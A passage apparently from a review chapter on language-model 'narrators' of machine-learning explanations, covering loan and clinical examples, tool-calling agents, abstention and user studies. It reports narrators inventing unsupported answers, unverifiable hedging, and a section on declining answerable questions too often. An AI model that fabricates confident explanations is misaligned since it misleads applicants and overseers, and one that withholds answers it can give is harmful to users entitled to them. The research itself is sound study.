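People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support when no narrator is involved. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, recruited 200 people in Britain, about four fifths of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from features such as age, BMI and glucose:

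- feature importance, a chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall
- a decision surface, a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as a decision tree or a logistic regression equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For the feature importance chart, a typical statement that was impossible to infer was that raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The chart shows how much each feature affects the prediction, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

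On the statements that the explanation settled, participants answered correctly 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. On the open statements, accuracy was highest for the counterfactual, at 39%, and significantly lower for the other three. Random guessing among the three options would have been right a third of the time. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four.

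Participants found the decision surface and feature importance easiest to understand and answered more of the settled questions about them correctly, but they were also more likely to read something into these explanations that wasn't there. Participants who scored higher on the settled questions did no better on the open ones.

Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On the open statements this reversed, and people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than people who saw that they couldn't. The reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

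One of the four comparisons is debatable. The researchers counted "blood pressure has the most impact on this prediction" as impossible to infer even for people who could see the whole decision tree. A complete tree determines every prediction, so no other model could share that explanation and behave differently. But the meaning of "most impact" is still open because it depends on the measure and on the comparison cases, just as SHAP values depend on the choice of background data. This doesn't affect the other three explanations.

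Xuan and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which readers who see that a feature affects the prediction conclude that it must be the most important one. General knowledge probably contributed too, since most people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. A narrator would base an invented answer on the same belief, because its training text comes from people who hold it. Readers who judge that answer by whether it sounds right are therefore comparing it with their own guess, which is based on the same belief.

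This study used no narrator, so it doesn't measure what narration adds. It still gives some reason for concern, because narration is meant to make explanations easier to read, and the easier explanations misled more people. The researchers doubt that listing an explanation's limits would be enough, because each explanation leaves too much unanswered to list. They propose showing explanations that cover one another's gaps.

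### Prompting and training narrators not to invent

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. Feustel and colleagues did this, but experts still rated the GPT replies less correct than the templates. Much of the difference came from the chart with the flipped axis, but the replies about counterfactuals also sometimes added assumptions or dropped conditions. In the loan example, such a reply might say that 80 thousand wins approval without mentioning that debt must stay the same. AbstentionBench found that a carefully written system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, made models decline to answer more often but did not solve the problem.

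Another approach is to put worked examples in the prompt. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) gave two open language models example explanations for a model that uses fitness tracker data to sort people into groups with better or worse well-being. The language models then had to explain new cases. Their rankings of features had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those from standard explanation methods, where 1 would mean an identical order.

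This strong result is also the most persuasive form of the objection about correct inventions. The researchers present their approach as a way to avoid running the well-being model and then the explanation method for each new case, so the language model infers a new person's ranking from the examples and its general knowledge. If the developers changed the well-being model in a way that left those examples intact, the language model would still give new people the same rankings, even where the changed model relied on different features. The correlation of 0.92 shows that the examples were a good guide to this particular model, but not that the language model can answer questions the examples leave open.

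Training the narrator goes further than prompting it. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVa-1.5 generate 2,000 conversations about explanations, removed the answers their detector classified as false, trained the model on the rest, and repeated this for five rounds. The removed answers included the claim that Grad-CAM, an image-explanation method, has no limitations. Annotators then rated ten answers from each model in each of three question categories. The share they judged factually correct rose from 77% to 87% for questions about the explanation shown, and from 70% to 80% for questions that went beyond it.

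Three annotators rated ten answers per category, so each gain amounts to about three ratings in thirty. A larger problem is that the detector can check only general statements about machine learning, so the results don't show whether EMCEE invents fewer answers to out-of-scope questions.

Training can also push a narrator in the opposite direction. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to discuss SHAP values for predictions of battery health. Earlier systems filled in templates, partly to avoid hallucinations, but the researchers considered templates too rigid. One of their goals was for the chatbot to draw inferences, combining the SHAP chart with knowledge about batteries to explain why the model made a prediction. A narrator that does this will give reasons that the SHAP values don't contain, and users may find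 it more helpful as a result.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training data that covers different kinds of uncertainty, including in the training for step-by-step reasoning. The same-answer test suggests a way to produce such data for narrators. Developers can build pairs of small models that share an explanation, as A and B do, and collect questions on which the two disagree. Any definite answer based on the explanation alone is then false for one of the two models, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounds plausible. A narrator that always gives a definite answer would be right exactly half the time on such pairs, however much it had learned about loans.

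## Calling further explanation tools

A narrator guesses about the effect of a raise because its prompt doesn't contain the answer, although running the lender's model would give it in a fraction of a second. An explanation tool is a function that the narrator can run on the explained model or its data. A reply based on the tool's result passes the same-answer test, because that result depends on which model the lender uses.

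### One call on the loan model

Suppose the applicant who earns 40 thousand and has high debt asks, "What if I had a higher income?" A narrator with tools goes through five steps:

1. It interprets the question. The applicant wants a score for a changed input, not the reasons for the present score.
2. It chooses a tool from a list of functions that the developers have described in its prompt. The function that recomputes a prediction after a change fits this question.
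3. It fills in the arguments, which are the applicant's record, the feature to change and the new value.
4. Ordinary program code runs the function on the lender's model and returns a number.
5. The narrator, or a fixed template, puts the number into words.

The language model isn't involved in the fourth step, so it can't invent the number. Mistakes can still enter at the other steps, and this question can go wrong at the third because "a higher income" doesn't specify a value. If the narrator fills in 60 thousand, model A returns 40 and the applicant hears that the lender would still refuse. If it fills in 80 thousand, model A returns 50 and the applicant hears that the loan would go through.

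The narrator could ask which income the applicant has in mind, or choose one and name it in the reply. It could also compute the whole response curve without choosing an income. A good reply would then be "If your debt stays as it is, your score would be 40 at 60 thousand and 50 at 80 thousand. You need 50." For someone who would use the raise to pay off debt, the narrator needs a different call that changes both income and debt.

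In the loan dialogue that Bello and colleagues published, GPT-4 answered the same question with its own figure and then offered to run a simulation. A narrator with tools should run the simulation before it replies.

### Matching questions to tools

| Question | Tool | What it needs | Result in model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would I score on 60 thousand? | Prediction on a changed input | The model | 40 |
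| How does my score change with income? | Response curve | The model | 10, 20, 40 and 50 |
| Which single change would get me the loan? | Counterfactual search | The model | An income of 80 thousand |
| Do people with low debt score above average? | Group statistics | The model and a set of cases | Yes, 50 against 40 |
| Who in the records resembles me? | Search for similar cases | The training records | Others on 40 thousand with high debt |

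Users can easily read too much into a list of similar cases, which only identifies the past applicants closest to this one by some measure of distance. To find out which of them led the model to give so few points for an income of 40 thousand, someone would have to retrain the model without certain records or estimate the effect of doing so.

Group statistics can include the approval rates of men and women if the lender recorded each applicant's sex. But no function can settle a value judgement, and running the loan model can't show what this applicant would do with a raise.

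### From a fixed grammar to agents

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) described a system in which a language model translates the user's question into a command in a small language that resembles SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The commands can select a group of cases, change a feature, compute predictions, rank features, find counterfactuals or look for patterns in the mistakes of the model being explained. Other software runs the command and inserts the results into fixed sentences, so the reply can't contain information that the language model made up.

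TalkToModel also restricts what the language model can write. At each step, any token that would break the grammar gets a probability of zero. The grammar includes the dataset's feature names, so a command can't refer to a feature that doesn't exist. Slack and colleagues checked the grammar against the XAI Question Bank, leaving out questions about social context, such as what results other people got. They found that it could express 30 of the remaining 31 questions.

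A language model may mistranslate a question even when the question can be expressed as a command. The researchers had crowd workers reword questions about diabetes, credit and reoffending. The best language model produced exactly the right command for 77% of the diabetes questions, 64% of the credit questions and 66% of the reoffending questions. For questions that needed a command structure absent from its training examples, the figures were 51%, 45% and 24%.

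The user study had much better results. Forty-five health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a conventional dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers, questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers, accuracy on those | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group, questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
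| Machine-learning group, accuracy on those | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the health workers' dashboard errors came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which required several steps on the dashboard. This is good evidence that people find facts about a model faster and more reliably by asking for them. But both interfaces could answer every question. The researchers also counted "could not determine" as a failure to complete the question, so the study did not test whether people notice when a question has no answer.

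In *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), the explained model is a language model that answers questions about facts and common sense. The same model also interprets the user's requests, so it serves as its own narrator. It first picks one of 21 operations, then fills in the arguments with the help of another prompt that gives examples of that operation. The largest of the five models tested produced exactly the right command for 88% of 119 test questions this way, compared with 67% when a grammar constrained its output as in TalkToModel.

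Some of LLMCheckup's operations return text that the language model writes about itself. A user can request a rationale for an answer, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether these rationales describe how the model reached its answers. They did test the operation that paraphrases a question, which should leave the model's answer unchanged. Mistral's answer stayed the same for only half of the commonsense questions. A narrator can therefore choose the right operation and still get a poor result. The researchers left a user study for later.

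Newer systems, often called agents, let a language model both choose the function and write the reply. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave GPT-4 five explanation methods to call. Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 twelve functions, including SHAP values, response curves, counterfactuals, similar cases and predictions after a change. These agents can handle questions in any wording and tailor the reply to the person. But without templates to constrain the reply, an agent can compute the income curve correctly and then invent a reason for its shape.

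To measure how well GPT-5.1 chose among its functions, Xuan and colleagues sampled 100 of the 1,251 queries that participants typed in their 316-person trial. They judged that it had picked an appropriate function for 83. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 89%. If it is 83% and errors are independent, about 39% of five-question conversations would have no wrong choice. The 83% figure isn't directly comparable with LLMCheckup's 88%, which required the whole command to be right but came from questions the researchers had written. Newer language models may well choose better.

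### How calls fail

A narrator can pick a function that returns a true answer to a different question. Suppose the applicant asks, "Is income the most important factor?" For this applicant, income and debt tie, with SHAP values of −10 each. But across all eight kinds of applicant in model A, the average size of the SHAP value is 15 points for income and 10 for debt, so income matters more overall. Xuan and colleagues instruct their agent, in capitals in the SHAP function's description, to treat such questions as being about the individual when users are discussing their own score. This is a sensible default, but it gives the wrong answer to an applicant who wants to know about the lender's general policy.

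Errors in the arguments are harder to spot. If someone asks for the average score of people with low debt, the correct answer in model A is 50. If the narrator leaves the low-debt condition out of the call, the function returns 40, which looks just as plausible. LLMCheckup guards against one such error by deleting any record number that the language model put in a command but the user never mentioned. TalkToModel's templates repeat the conditions in the reply ("on data with age greater than 30"), so users can notice if one is missing.

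Functions also return results for inputs unlike any real case. In TalkToModel's sample conversation, a user asks what would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their BMI were 10 points higher, and the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53% to 70%. The command changes only BMI, so some of the altered records may combine values that no patient has. Similarly, the loan model would return 50 for an income of 80 thousand with high debt even if nobody in the lender's records fitted that description. The 50 correctly predicts what the lender's model would do, but no repayment history would support it. The function could return the number of similar records along with the score, and the narrator could mention that number when it is low.

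Different explanation methods can rank the same features differently, and the narrator then has to choose one or report the disagreement. TalkToModel chooses. It computes SHAP values and several versions of LIME, and scores each list by how much the prediction changes when random noise disturbs the features at the top:

score for one set of features = (1/N) × Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the case, εₙ is one of N = 10,000 draws of small random noise, and m is a row of ones and zeros that limits the noise to the chosen features. The system computes this score for the top feature, the top two and so on, up to half of the features. It then adds up the scores and usually shows the user the method with the highest total.

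This favours methods that find which features most affect the prediction near the case. Moving the loan applicant's income one step up or down changes the score by 20 or 10 points, an average of 15, while switching debt changes it by 20. A similar test would therefore select a list with debt at the top, although the two features have equal SHAP values. Both rankings are right about model A, because one measures the effect of nearby changes and the other compares the applicant with the average applicant. The narrator would need to explain this difference to an applicant who has already seen the SHAP values, or the new ranking would seem to contradict them.

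Sometimes no function fits the question. TalkToModel's grammar turns every question into a valid command, and the published list has no command for "none of these". When LLMCheckup's model names an operation that doesn't exist, the system substitutes the existing one whose name or description is closest in meaning. These rules prevent error messages, but they can also replace a question the system can't answer with one it can. For example, an applicant might ask, "Do people like me repay their loans?" If the nearest function returns similar applicants and their predicted scores, the narrator may reply that most people like them scored below 50, which describes the model's predictions and not whether those people repaid.

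None of these papers measures how often this happens. The translation tests for TalkToModel and LLMCheckup had a correct command for every question, and the 83% for GPT-5.1 doesn't separate out queries that no function could answer. Language models often fail to decline unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, so agents may not reliably decline them either. Developers could add a function that records "no suitable tool", so that the language model has a valid function to call in these cases.

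Even a well-chosen call produces a new explanation with its own scope. In an example from Slack and colleagues, a user asks how lowering glucose by ten would change the likelihood of diabetes in men over twenty, and the system reports that the likelihood would fall by 20%. As with the heart disease chatbot, this figure describes the model's predictions, not the men's actual risk.

### Misreadings that survive the right explanation

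Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. Each session lasted 70 to 90 minutes and focused on an applicant named Alex, to whom a neural network had given a score of 31. In the first stage, participants saw his SHAP values, a counterfactual and his response curves one at a time, and for each they answered the four questions described earlier.

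Participants generally read each explanation correctly but seldom noticed what it left out. All nine judged which features mattered most from the size or shape of the response curves. Seven assumed that the features named in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and four took the sign or size of a SHAP value to show what would happen if the feature changed. Participants also applied the trends in Alex's curves to other applicants.

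In the second stage, participants saw all three explanations side by side on a dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. Many kept relying on the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm it. One participant had ranked the features from the response curves, saw that the SHAP values seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank features. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

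The third stage added a chatbot that chose a suitable function for each question and presented the result. This made the relevant information easier to find, but participants often still misread the explanations. One read the SHAP values and still believed that a counterfactual shows which features are important. Another, who had been using the response curves to rank features, read the SHAP explanation and insisted, "I would rather use ICE to find the information". A third was confused when the chatbot ranked the features differently for all applicants than for Alex. Model A would produce the same kind of difference, with a tie for one applicant but income ranked first overall.

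The chatbot never told participants why the explanation they started with couldn't answer their question. Someone who believes that a counterfactual ranks features can accept the SHAP values as additional information and still hold that belief. This could matter little once they have the right answer, but they will probably misread the next counterfactual they receive, perhaps in a letter with no chatbot to ask.

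Nine interviews can show that this happens but not how often, and the researchers don't report how many participants kept each misreading after using the chatbot. Participants had also answered the same questions twice by then, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. The study had no comparison group, but its results led Xuan and colleagues to build the version they tested on 316 people. That version also states what the original explanation can't show.

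### Decisions with a tool-calling agent

Explanation tools could also help people decide when to follow a model's advice. He and colleagues tested this with 306 people, who each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the advice. The other four could also explore five types of explanation: SHAP values, counterfactuals, a chart of how a feature affects predictions in general, the path through a decision tree, and predictions for an altered applicant. One of these groups used a dashboard. Two used a chatbot with buttons and menus, and one version of the chatbot steered participants towards the features they had relied on in their first decision. The last group could type questions to the GPT-4 agent.

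The table gives group averages, all on a scale from 0 to 1. "Correct self-reliance" is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. "Correct switching" is the share in which they took the advice when it was right and their own answer was wrong.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with advice | Correct self-reliance | Correct switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
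| Advice only | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot with steering | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 agent | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

People with the agent were about as accurate as people with no explanations, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. Correct self-reliance fell from 0.57 to 0.11, so people who had been right usually gave up their answer when the AI was wrong. All four groups with explanations did significantly worse on this measure than the advice-only group, and the agent group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group.

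Accuracy hardly changed because the agent group also accepted more good advice. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time, better than any group's average. If only accuracy on these ten cases mattered, relying on the AI more would have been sensible. But lenders usually keep a person in the process to catch the model's mistakes, and people with the agent caught fewer of them.

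He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understood the system better than they did. The study doesn't test this directly. The groups did not differ significantly in how clear, complete or useful they found the explanations, and the agent group reported slightly, but not significantly, lower trust than the other groups with explanations. Fatigue is another possible cause, since the agent group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the advice-only group.

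The agent group also scored significantly worse than the dashboard and chatbot groups on understanding the features. The score compared the three features that participants said had influenced their own decision with the SHAP ranking for the AI's prediction. This measure is imperfect because someone who knew which features the AI used but disagreed with it would get a low score.

The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so its results need replication. They don't report how often GPT-4 called the wrong function or misdescribed a result, so it is unclear whether errors or accurate explanations of bad advice misled people.

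Accurate explanations could well have had this effect. TalkToModel's users had to find out what a model does, and its functions show this directly. Participants in the loan study had to work out when the model was wrong, and none of their five types of explanation addressed this. SHAP values break down a wrong score in the same way as a correct one. TalkToModel has a command that searches for patterns in a model's errors. In its sample conversation, the command finds a group of 53 patients for whom the diabetes model is wrong 62% of the time. A loan officer who learned that the applicant belonged to such a group would have a reason to doubt the advice, but He and colleagues did not give their agent such a function.

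## Declining to answer and stating the limits of the evidence

Some questions have no suitable explanation tool, and some narrators have no tools at all. In either case, the narrator can decline to answer instead of inventing an answer. Some ways of declining leave the user much better informed than others.

### Six replies to one question

Suppose the narrator's prompt contains the applicant's score of 20, the pass mark of 50, the baseline of 40 and the two SHAP values of −10, but nothing else about the lender's model. The applicant asks, "Would a raise get me the loan?"

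| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't answer that question." |
| General disclaimer | "Explanations of AI decisions may be incomplete or inaccurate." |
| Scope statement | "Your explanation shows how your present income and debt took your score from the average of 40 down to 20. It doesn't show your score on a higher income, because two models can give you these same figures and still treat a raise differently. Running the lender's model on your new income would settle it." |
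| Labelled guess | "Most lenders give more points for a higher income. That is general knowledge about lending, and I have no evidence that this lender's model does the same." |
| Clarifying question | "What would you earn after the raise, and would you use any of it to pay off your debt?" |
| Referral to a person | "The lender's credit team can run your application again with a different income. Ask them for your score at the income you expect." |

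The bare refusal doesn't mislead anyone about the lender's model, but the applicant can't tell whether the narrator lacks the information, the lender forbids the answer or the question made no sense. The general disclaimer doesn't help the applicant tell supported claims from unsupported ones, because developers can attach it to every reply, including a correct reading of the −10.

A scope statement is a claim about the explanation and can be false. If the prompt also contained the applicant's income curve, the scope statement in the table would be wrong, because the curve gives the score at each income. A reader can test a scope statement by looking for two models that share the explanation but give different scores after the raise, as models A and B do.

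Xuan and colleagues recommend mentioning only the limit that affects the user's question and the property of the method that causes it. A full list would leave users to work out which limits matter. They also recommend following the statement with an explanation that does answer the question. They base this on research into refutation texts, which are teaching materials that name a misconception, explain why it is wrong and supply the correct idea. According to the studies they cite, these texts change people's minds more reliably than the correct idea alone.

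The labelled guess gives the applicant a tentative answer when nobody is available to run the model. The narrator has to keep marking it as a guess, though, because a later reference to "the extra points from your raise" may lead the applicant to take it for a finding.

A clarifying question helps only if the user can supply everything that is missing. If the narrator can run model A, it needs only the new income, and once the applicant replies "60 thousand" it can report a score of 40. A narrator that has only the SHAP values still cannot answer after that reply, and its question will have given the applicant false hope.

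A referral should lead to someone who has the access or authority the narrator lacks. The credit team can run the model, and an auditor with the lender's records can compare approval rates for men and women. The person who decided to use income can address whether it should count at all. Sending the applicant to a call centre whose staff see the same two SHAP values only delays an answer.

### Replies that nobody can check

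Some replies sound like cautious answers but contain no claim that could turn out to be wrong. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that uses a points rule to decide which patients with chest pain see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart trace and a raised level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, add one point each. An age over 65 adds half a point, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts one. Patients with at least two points get the appointment.

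An older patient with an abnormal trace and raised troponin has 2.5 points. Anyone on the staff can work out that with normal troponin, the patient would have had 1.5 points and no appointment.

The clinic then adds a chatbot that makes its own recommendations. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed. It replies, "It depends on the overall picture", and adds that it would still lean towards the appointment. Pafla and colleagues object that the staff can't check this reply against a stable set of factors with known effects. The chatbot in their scenario makes the recommendations itself, but one that only explains a separate model's loan decisions could easily give the same kind of answer.

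If a narrator tells the applicant that the effect of a raise "depends on the overall picture", no result could prove that reply wrong. The reply is also misleading, because it implies that the lender's model gives no definite answer. For a fixed debt level, the model gives exactly one score for each income. The uncertainty comes from information missing from the narrator's prompt. An applicant who doesn't realise this may never ask the lender to run the model.

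A reply can include the word "depends" and still be precise. For example, a narrator that has run model A could say, "At 60 thousand, your score depends on your debt. It would be 40 if your debt stays high and 60 if you pay it off."

Hedging words do little to separate language models' right answers from their wrong ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, a 2026 study of hallucination and overconfidence, models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Using hedges to spot errors worked only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

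The same experiments included questions that left out something essential, such as who or what the question was about. When the models answered instead of asking for clarification, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that context was missing. These questions were not about explanations, but "would a raise help?" is also incomplete when the user doesn't give an income.

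### Detecting an out-of-scope question

A narrator can give a scope statement only if some part of the system detects that the question is out of scope. Developers can base this detection on a grammar, a written record of each method's limits, or the language model's own judgement.

A grammar defines the commands that a system accepts, so the system could tell users that it cannot answer a question with no valid command. *CoXQL* (2024), a dataset of requests for explanations, pairs each request with a command. The command about a model's mistakes can end in "count" or "sample", so it fits "How many predictions are wrong?" but not "Why are most of the wrong ones about people on low incomes?" A system with only this command could reject the second question.

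This warning disappears if the developers force the language model to write only valid commands, as Slack and colleagues did for TalkToModel because invalid commands made the system fail. Even when a system allows invalid commands, they aren't a reliable warning, since a language model can write an invalid command for a question that the grammar covers.

The result of a valid command also may not answer the question. Slack and colleagues counted whether the model uses a given feature at all among the standard questions their grammar covers. TalkToModel translates this question into a command that ranks the feature's importance. But a feature ranked last may still influence some predictions, so the ranking doesn't answer the question.

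The usual tests of these systems do not reveal the problem. *SimXAI* (2026) tests whether a system picks the correct function in single questions, short exchanges and whole conversations. This is harder and more realistic than testing single questions alone, but the scoring gives no credit for recognizing that no function is correct unless the developers include "none of these" among the functions.

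Xuan and colleagues use a written record instead. For each explanation method, they describe its purpose (what it is meant to show), its mechanism (how it produces the result) and its boundaries (what nobody can infer from it), including the misreadings that came up in their interviews. In the entry for SHAP values, for example, they explain that the method compares one applicant's present details with those of an average applicant. The chart therefore accounts for the current score but doesn't predict the effect of a change.

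When a user asks a question, GPT-5.1 works out what they want to know and compares this with the record for the explanation on the screen. If the explanation covers the question, the chatbot answers from it. If not, the chatbot states the relevant limit, runs a more suitable explanation tool and explains why that tool fits.

With the record, the language model doesn't have to recall the limits of SHAP from training, and experts can check the entries in advance. But GPT-5.1 still has to match each question to the right entry. A record organised by method can also fail to show that a question can be answered by combining several pieces of information. For example, the record would put the effect of switching to low debt out of scope for SHAP values, even if the prompt also contained enough facts about the scoring formula and the background data to work it out.

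Leaving the decision entirely to the language model is the simplest option, but the evidence for it is poor. The AbstentionBench results showed that models often answer questions they should decline. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested this more directly by removing the correct answer from multiple-choice clinical questions and offering "insufficient information" as an option. Most models still chose one of the remaining wrong answers. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, chose "insufficient information" much less often than the others. A narrator's task is harder because "the explanation doesn't show this" isn't listed among its possible replies.

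Language models may also fail to notice that the information they have is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, a 2026 study of small models, replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and placed it among four passages that didn't contain the answer. The models were supposed to decline, but according to the study's title, prompting them to do so failed. A narrator has a similar problem when an attribution method misdescribes the lender's model, because a wrong SHAP value looks like any other number in the narrator's prompt.

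### Why confidence is the wrong test

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when a language model should decline to answer. It argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

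They suggest penalising errors and stating the penalty in the instructions. For a chosen threshold t between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect this many points for answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper prints 2 points for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.

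The rule works well for questions such as a person's date of birth. It works badly for a narrator, which can be confident about lenders in general without any evidence about this one. Suppose again that nine in ten of the models that could have produced the applicant's explanation give a higher score at 60 thousand. A well-calibrated narrator would be 90% confident that the raise would increase the score. At t = 0.75, it could expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points for an unqualified yes, so it should answer under this rule. But nothing in the prompt shows whether this lender's model is among the one in ten that lower the score.

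A higher threshold doesn't solve this. At t = 0.95, the narrator would decline the question about the raise. But it might be 99% confident that a model predicts a higher risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, which was false for the model Caruana and colleagues studied.

A threshold could also suppress good evidence. If the lender uses model B and the narrator runs it at an income of 60 thousand, the score is 15, which is lower than the applicant's present score. The narrator might doubt this odd result and withhold it, although it is correct and the applicant needs to know it.

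Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover errors that depend on context missing from both the prompt and the reply. The lender's scoring table is an example of such context. They also point out that a model can express uncertainty without saying "I don't know", for example by leaving out details or asking a question.

A narrator should instead check where an answer comes from. If the answer follows from the prompt or from a tool's result, the narrator should give it. Otherwise, it should make a scope statement. It can then use its confidence to decide whether to add a labelled guess, since a guess that is right nine times in ten is more useful to the applicant than one that is right half the time.

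Developers could still apply the penalty for errors to pairs of models that share an explanation, such as A and B. A narrator that always gives a definite answer is right for only one model in each pair, so with a penalty of 3 it averages (1 − 3)/2 = −1 point, while declining scores 0.

### Refusing too often

A scope statement does harm when the narrator could have answered the question. An applicant who asks how many points their debt took off should get the number. If they get a paragraph about the limits of SHAP values instead, they miss the answer and may start to ignore scope statements.

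*Sufficient Context* (2024) has the closest data on how many correct answers are lost when models decline. It tested language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. When the documents didn't contain enough information, the models often made up an answer instead of declining, but they still answered a large share of the questions correctly. Claude declined more often than Gemini and GPT in these cases and gave fewer correct answers. Requiring every model to decline whenever the information was insufficient would have eliminated all of these correct answers.

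The loss would probably be smaller for a narrator. A language model may have learned a public fact from its training text even if the retrieved documents don't mention it, but it is very unlikely to have learned a particular lender's scoring table. It has learned how lenders generally behave, and it can still offer this as a labelled guess.

The share of scope statements that are unnecessary also depends on how often people ask out-of-scope questions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of out-of-scope questions but also wrongly flags 10% of answerable ones. If 30 of every 100 questions are out of scope, it produces 27 correct scope statements and 7 unnecessary ones, so about a fifth are mistakes. If 77.5 of every 100 are out of scope, as in the credit trial that Xuan and colleagues ran, it produces about 70 correct statements and 2 unnecessary ones. Developers who tune a detector on conversations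 like those in the trial may therefore underestimate how often it will irritate ordinary users.

Xuan and colleagues included questions that the explanation could answer, to test whether their system made people too cautious when reading explanations. They don't report how often their chatbot withheld an answer that the explanation contained.

### The trial with 316 people

The researchers recruited 320 people online and excluded four who failed attention checks. Most participants reported little knowledge of AI. Each person saw either SHAP values or response curves for the credit-limit model from the interviews.

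For each type of explanation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions, with 51 to 54 people in each group. The first had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second added a chatbot that made scope statements but offered no further explanations. In the third, the chatbot made the same kind of scope statement and then showed a complementary explanation that could answer the question.

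Participants first studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. Every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Condition | Out-of-scope questions, SHAP values | Out-of-scope questions, response curves | Answerable questions, SHAP values |
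|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% | 67.6% |
| Chatbot with scope statements | 49.7% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Chatbot with scope statements and complementary explanations | 65.7% | 60.6% | 80.4% |

People given only the SHAP values and a note did about as well on the out-of-scope questions as random guessing, which would be right about 28% of the time. Scope statements raised recognition of these questions by 21 percentage points for SHAP values and 18 for response curves. Adding complementary explanations raised it by a further 16 and 26 points, respectively. All these differences were statistically significant. Even with the full system, people drew an unsupported conclusion on more than a third of the out-of-scope questions.

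The chatbots didn't seem to make people choose "cannot tell" too often, since people who had used either one answered more of the answerable questions about SHAP values correctly. For response curves, the full system raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.4 points, which was also significant.

The overall scores reported for SHAP values are less reliable. Weighting the separate figures by the number of questions, four answerable and six out-of-scope, gives an overall accuracy of about 44% without a chatbot and 72% with the full system, but Xuan and colleagues report 49.3% and 76.0%. The difference between the groups is nearly the same either way.

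People who saw SHAP values with scope statements alone rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. Those who also got complementary explanations gave higher ratings. Detail ratings for response curves did not differ significantly. Xuan and colleagues suggest that scope statements drew attention to what was missing. That would make the lower rating fairly accurate, because the SHAP values lacked the details people had asked about. For both explanation types, people found the chatbot more useful when it also gave complementary explanations.

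The trial can't show how much of the full system's benefit came from the scope statements, because no group received complementary explanations without them. Xuan and colleagues left out such a group because their interviews had suggested that further explanations alone don't reliably correct misreadings. But a chatbot that only ran the right tool might have produced some of the gain. Extra time may also have contributed, since the groups with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the groups without one.

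The researchers also coached participants on some of the test material. Before the conversation, they told participants that their goal was to identify what the explanation could and couldn't show. They suggested questions such as whether the chart described one applicant or many, and the later test included questions on this. The gains therefore show that people can learn an explanation's limits when they set out to look for them. Participants took the test right after the conversations, so the results don't show whether they would remember those limits months later.

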